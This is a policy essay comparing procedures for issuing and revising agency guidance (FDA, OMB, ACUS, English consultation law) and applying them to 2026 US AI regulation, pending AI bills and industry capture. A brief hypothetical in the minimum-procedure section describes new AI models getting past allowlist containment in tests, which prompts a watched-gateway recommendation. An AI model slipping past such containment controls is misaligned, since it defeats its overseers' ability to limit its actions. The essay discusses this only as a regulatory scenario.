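Some lawyers think guidance supports the rule of law, and that the real danger is officials using wide powers without any published policy. Kenneth Culp Davis made this case in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He wanted agencies to publish policy statements, reasons and precedents before they knew enough to write full regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, accepted much of this in its *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007), although the bulletin's purpose was to restrain guidance. The office wrote that good guidance can "channel the discretion of agency employees" and help them treat similar people alike. The Department of Justice (2021) added that guidance is often clearer than the statutes and regulations it explains.

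The export directive to Anthropic supports Davis. The Commerce Department had broad power but no published policy on when it would use that power against an AI model. Even one page of guidance, revised monthly, would have given developers some warning and critics a standard to hold officials to.

Guidance limits officials only if it covers how they will act. The October 2026 practices cover what developers should do, so they don't restrain anyone in government. Parrillo found that a policy that does constrain an agency's staff can also bind the public in practice.

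### Four procedures for making guidance

The FDA has the most developed American procedure for issuing guidance. It wrote good guidance practices in 1997, Congress put parts of them into a statute the same year, and the agency turned them into a regulation in 2000. FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019) divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, and complex scientific or highly controversial issues. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes.

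For a Level 1 document, the FDA takes these steps:

1. It may hold meetings or workshops before it writes anything.
2. It announces a draft in the Federal Register, posts it online and invites comments.
3. It reviews the comments and makes changes where it thinks them appropriate.
4. It announces and posts the final version, and starts to use it.

For a Level 2 document, the FDA posts the text, normally applies it at once, and takes comments afterwards. Anyone can comment on any guidance at any time or ask the FDA to withdraw it. A firm may use an alternative approach that satisfies the statute and regulations, and FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Someone who thinks an official is treating guidance as binding can complain to that official's supervisor, then up the chain of command, then to the agency's ombudsman.

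The FDA decides which level its guidance falls under. Eurofins, a testing company, reported that in early 2026 the agency's medical device centre used Level 2 guidance for substantial changes. The FDA has acknowledged that it issues most Level 2 guidance without a Federal Register notice, so a small firm could easily miss such a change. The regulation's definition of guidance also excludes documents on internal FDA procedures, which may be why the e-cigarette memos never went through these steps.

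The 2007 bulletin extended a weaker version of the FDA's system to most of the executive branch, though not to independent agencies. A senior official must approve any "significant" guidance. The agency must date it, identify the version it replaces, list it online and accept comments, but need not answer them. If the agency itself estimates that the guidance is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must also publish a draft, take comments and post a response. Citizens for Sensible Safeguards, a coalition of public-interest groups, objected to the draft bulletin because it feared that guidance would become as slow as rulemaking and that approval by senior officials would make it more political.

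The Administrative Conference of the United States, which commissioned Parrillo's interviews, gives advice that agencies are free to ignore. Its 2017 recommendation on policy statements asked agencies to give people a fair chance to argue for another lawful approach and, like Parrillo, wanted them to publish their reasons when they accept one. It said that if frontline officials refuse, the appeal should go to someone other than their direct superior. The Conference's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) applied most of this to interpretive rules. It added that people should be able to ask an agency to modify, rescind or waive a rule, and that the agency should consider reasonable reliance when it decides.

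The Conference opposed requiring agencies to take comments on all guidance, for two reasons. An agency without enough staff might keep documents in draft for years, leaving people unsure whether to follow them. And an agency that had taken comments might consider its guidance so legitimate that it stopped making legislative rules. To deal with the first problem, the Conference suggested that agencies could state in a draft when it would automatically take effect or lapse.

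English judges have developed standards for consultation that courts enforce. In the *Gunning* case (1985), parents challenged Brent Council's plans to reorganise its schools. Their barrister, Stephen Sedley, later the judge in *Bhatt Murphy*, proposed four requirements, and the court accepted them:

- The public body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It gives enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
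- It allows adequate time.
- It conscientiously considers the responses before it decides.

These standards apply even when a body consults voluntarily. In *Moseley* (2014), Haringey Council asked residents about a plan to make poorer households pay more council tax after the government cut its funding. The UK Supreme Court held the consultation unlawful because the council had implied there was no other way to cover the shortfall, although it could have raised the tax generally, cut services or used its reserves. If an AI regulator consulted on a gateway without mentioning cheaper alternatives, a court could hold that consultation unlawful for the same reason.

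### Urgent changes

| Procedure | Who decides that a change can't wait | What officials still have to do | Whether courts can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation | The FDA | Publish the text, invite comments at once and review them | Probably, since it is a binding regulation |
| 2007 bulletin | The agency head, with the White House's regulatory office | Tell that office and comply as far as practicable | No |
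| Administrative Conference | The agency | Consider taking comments afterwards | No |
| *Gunning* | The public body, subject to review | Consult fairly in the time available, if it consults | Yes |

The FDA's urgent route works on a large scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency used it to issue dozens of guidance documents on subjects such as tests and ventilators, and took comments after they were in effect. The FDA promises to revise the guidance "when appropriate", but the route provides no reply to comments, so a critic who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone read the objection.

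The 2007 bulletin has an exemption that could cover much living guidance. The budget office did not want the National Weather Service to take comments on each heat advisory, so it let agencies exempt guidance that they issue routinely and often. An agency that updated its containment advice every month could claim the same exemption, though a heat advisory is out of date within days and no one has to rebuild a test environment to follow it. The bulletin also excludes guidance on military functions, and the White House might invoke that exclusion for a framework that relies on the NSA.

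British law has no separate emergency route, and urgency doesn't excuse a one-sided consultation. In April 2020 the Education Secretary relaxed safeguards for children in care because of the pandemic. He had informally consulted councils and care providers, but not the Children's Commissioner or groups representing the children. In the *Article 39* case later that year, the Court of Appeal held that he had acted unlawfully. He had time to consult the organisations he was regulating, so he could also have consulted someone representing the children. The changes were regulations, not guidance, but the reasoning would help Osier if officials rushed out a new version of the guidance after consulting only developers.

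The Administrative Conference of the United States also urges agencies to remember that people like Osier often have no chance to be heard except when the agency adopts the guidance.

### Reversals in Washington

American policy on guidance has changed often enough to make it hard to plan around. In October 2019 President Trump signed two executive orders. Executive Order 13891 required agencies to put all their guidance in a searchable online database and to treat anything missing from it as no longer in effect. Agencies also had to accept comments on significant guidance for at least 30 days and respond to major concerns, unless they had good cause not to. Executive Order 13892 barred agencies from penalising people under standards they had not made public. President Biden revoked both orders on his first day in office, in January 2021.

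The Justice Department followed the same course. It restricted guidance in 2017 and its use in civil enforcement in 2018, then wrote the restrictions into its regulations in 2020. In July 2021 the department rescinded the two earlier memos, finding that they had discouraged useful guidance and caused side disputes in litigation. The department's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) rescinded the 2021 memo and asked for a report within 30 days on how to eliminate improper guidance. Two weeks earlier, Trump had rescinded Biden's revocation of the 2019 orders, which left it unclear whether those orders were back in force.

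Two bills would write some of this into law. The House passed the Guidance Out of Darkness Act, or GOOD Act, on 3 March 2025 and sent it to the Senate, which had failed to act on an earlier version. The Congressional Record's *Guidance Out of Darkness Act* (2025) shows support from both parties, though they disagreed about why the bill was needed. James Comer, its Republican sponsor, said agencies had taken down their guidance pages after Biden's revocation. Gerry Connolly, the leading Democrat on the committee, replied that the documents were already public and that the bill would only make them easier to find.

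The GOOD Act would require agencies to publish guidance on a single website on the day they issue it, and to keep rescinded documents there with the date of withdrawal. It covers policies on "technical" issues, so it would apply to the October practices. It might not cover the White House framework, because it exempts anything the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), has made less progress. A House committee sent it to the full House in March 2026. The bill would require guidance to state on its first page that it does not bind the public or the agency. The requirement applies only to documents that rely on section 553's exemption for guidance, and the October practices fit that exemption poorly. The required statement also describes guidance as clarifying existing requirements or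 policies, which would be misleading on a document that recommends something new.

The FDA's procedure has lasted since 2000 under presidents with very different views of regulation, probably because it rests on a statute and a regulation rather than an executive order or a memo, which a new administration can easily revoke.

### Who writes American AI guidance

NIST has often taken comments on AI guidance without any legal duty to do so. It released a draft of its guide to the risks of generative AI on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and published the final version on 26 July. It also took comments on two drafts of its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, the first published in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. These procedures are respectable by the *Gunning* standards, since NIST asked for comments while the text could still change.

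The White House framework had nothing comparable. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source familiar with the August briefing who said that only a handful of companies attended. Smaller and open-source developers feared that the largest firms were shaping rules that would affect the whole market. Some companies with open models didn't know whether they could submit them for review. Being left out of review spares them a delay, but they worried that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. It is hard to say how much business they would lose. They could at least have raised this concern if officials had published a draft.

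The framework also raised the question of who should write the standards. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". NIST is the obvious candidate, but it has problems too.

The centre at NIST that worked on the October practices has had no permanent head for months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, the Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been filling in. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

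Critics worried that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Nothing published shows that the White House changed the October practices, and a President who answers to voters has a legitimate interest in what the centre does. But when the arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot tell a lawful instruction about priorities from pressure to change a technical finding.

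The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. This also weakens its guidance. If the centre recommended a gateway because new models had got past allowlists in its tests, developers and critics would need to see those tests to judge the recommendation.

The centre is also poorly placed to be independent of developers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it needs developers' consent to test their models. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent evaluator, but the centre would find it awkward to criticise OpenAI if it owed part of its budget to the company's lobbying.

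### The three federal bills

The main proposals in Congress differ on who would judge developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, the Commerce Department would license private verification organisations to decide whether each very large developer's safety framework was adequate. A third-party auditor would certify that the developer was following the framework. Commerce would write the licensing criteria and intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

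The Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies, not private firms, so private verifiers could update their standards very quickly and would have no duty to take comments from Osier. PolicyRisk's summary adds that the bill would exempt their assessment reports from freedom of information requests and give them broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. People could still sue over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The verifiers' working standards could therefore become a kind of living guidance that the public never sees, unless Commerce made publication a condition of the licence.

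The FRONTIER Act also makes little provision for supervising the verifiers, according to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. An earlier draft from June would have established the NIST centre by statute within the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. LegiScan lists the July bill as pending before a House committee. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

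Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require a regulator in the Commerce Department to approve an advanced model before release. Developers would then be under pressure to follow the regulator's guidance on applications, much as drug companies are with the FDA's. This bill would most need a procedure like the FDA's, including a right to propose alternatives. In September, Schiff had also favoured independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

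The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments on the text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, with "due process" for developers. States could set stronger standards. Transformer reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. These evaluators would learn sooner than anyone else when advice was out of date, though people who work in a company's offices for years can come to share its views.

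| Bill | Who would judge developers | How the standards could change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Licensed private verifiers and auditors | Verifiers revise their own methods; Commerce revises the licensing criteria |
| MONITOR | A regulator in the Commerce Department, before release | The regulator revises what it expects of applicants |
| SAFE AI | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | The regulator revises federal standards; states may add stronger ones |

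Some entries on how standards could change are inferences from who would hold the power, since the bills may still change substantially. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the President. A statute could make political pressure easier to see by requiring the regulator to publish its technical findings and any written instruction to change them.

### A minimum procedure

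The best parts of these procedures would fit together into something quick enough for AI. It would have six elements:

- **Version history.** The agency keeps every version online with its dates and a marked-up list of changes.
- **Reasons.** Each substantive change comes with the evidence behind it, the alternatives the agency rejected, and a list of outsiders who helped to write it. The agency can withhold details that would help an attacker, but it says that it has done so.
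- **Comment.** Anyone can comment before an ordinary change or straight after an urgent one.
- **A reasoned answer.** The agency answers each significant objection in writing, whether or not it accepts it. It can answer similar comments together and dismiss frivolous ones briefly.
- **Expiry.** An urgent version lapses after 90 days and an ordinary one after a year, unless the agency renews it.
- **Senior approval.** A named official signs each version and is responsible for the answers.

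The fourth element goes beyond current American practice for most guidance. The FDA need not answer comments, and the 2007 bulletin requires answers only for guidance with large economic effects. The Administrative Conference asks for published reasons mainly when an agency accepts an alternative, although people most need an explanation when the agency refuses one.

| Type of change | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | Delay |
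|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with no change in the advice | An entry in the version history | Comments at any time | None |
| Urgent | Short reasons and a signature | 21 days for comments; answers by day 45; expiry on day 90 | About 2 days |
| Ordinary | 3 days to write up the reasons, 21 for comments, 14 for answers and 2 for approval | Expiry after a year | About 40 days |

These are estimates, and the 14 days for answers may be optimistic. NIST took 54 days to finish its generative AI guide after comments closed. At that pace an ordinary change would take about 80 days, long enough for a developer to release one or two new models. But that guide was long and covered many risks, while an agency would usually revise only a few recommendations. Forty days is a tolerable wait if anything dangerous can go through the urgent route.

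Officials would be tempted to call everything urgent. The expiry date limits this if the agency must answer the comments on an urgent version before renewing it. But expiry might also remove a needed safeguard or revive an older version that no longer works. The agency should therefore mark the lapsed text as expired without restoring the older one. The agency could no longer cite the expired text against Tarn, and Tarn could no longer rely on it for a statutory defence, but Osier could still use it in court to show what Tarn knew.

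Suppose the agency learns on 1 March that new models can get past allowlists. On 3 March it issues an urgent version that recommends a watched gateway, with a summary of its tests. By 24 March Tarn has objected that staff can't watch a test for several days without a break, and Osier has asked for a recommendation that developers warn victims within 24 hours. The agency answers both by 17 April. It might tell Tarn that an automated alarm is enough at night, and Osier that 24 hours is too short to identify every victim. Osier would not get the recommendation it wanted, but it could take the agency's reason to Congress, to the press or, if a binding duty backed the guidance, perhaps to a court.

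The Commerce Department wouldn't need new power over developers to adopt this procedure, because departments can regulate their own conduct. If it adopted the procedure in a binding regulation, courts could probably enforce the steps under *Accardi*. The October practices also came from NSA and CISA, so the three agencies would have to agree on which of them signs each version and answers comments. Five extra staff at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year. The government could afford that, but it is a tenth of the NIST centre's present budget.

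### Capture by the largest firms

The most serious objection is that this procedure would help the firms with the most lawyers and engineers. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) looked at 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did.

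The problem may be worse in frontier AI, because developers know more than the government about their own models and can put great resources into policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that on 2 June, while Washington was looking for an approach, OpenAI published a full framework for federal regulation. It proposed writing recent state laws into federal law, strengthening the NIST centre and then overriding the states. Osier couldn't have written a federal framework. The July FRONTIER Act would also have prevented new state laws on several of the same subjects. This overlap doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the bill, since the bill's sponsors had released their own draft the same week as OpenAI's framework.

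A right to a reasoned answer could worsen this imbalance. A developer could file 200 detailed objections to each version, and answering them would take staff time that the agency might have used for testing. AI makes such objections easy to write, but companies could flood an agency with comments even before that. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal rulemaking on internet regulation were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had generated 8.5 million of them.

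The procedure can reduce these risks but not remove them. The agency should answer arguments and ignore how many people submit them, and it could limit each organisation to its ten most important objections. The list of outside contributors would show whether a draft came mostly from developers. Funding would help people who disagree with the developers more than disclosure would. From 1975 the Federal Trade Commission could pay groups that couldn't otherwise afford to take part in its rulemaking, though Congress later cut the programme back. An AI regulator could fund independent engineers to argue for people who might be harmed, and require officials to answer the engineers' arguments separately.

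Dropping the procedure wouldn't exclude developers. The largest ones saw the August framework before anyone else did, and they got that access without a comment period.
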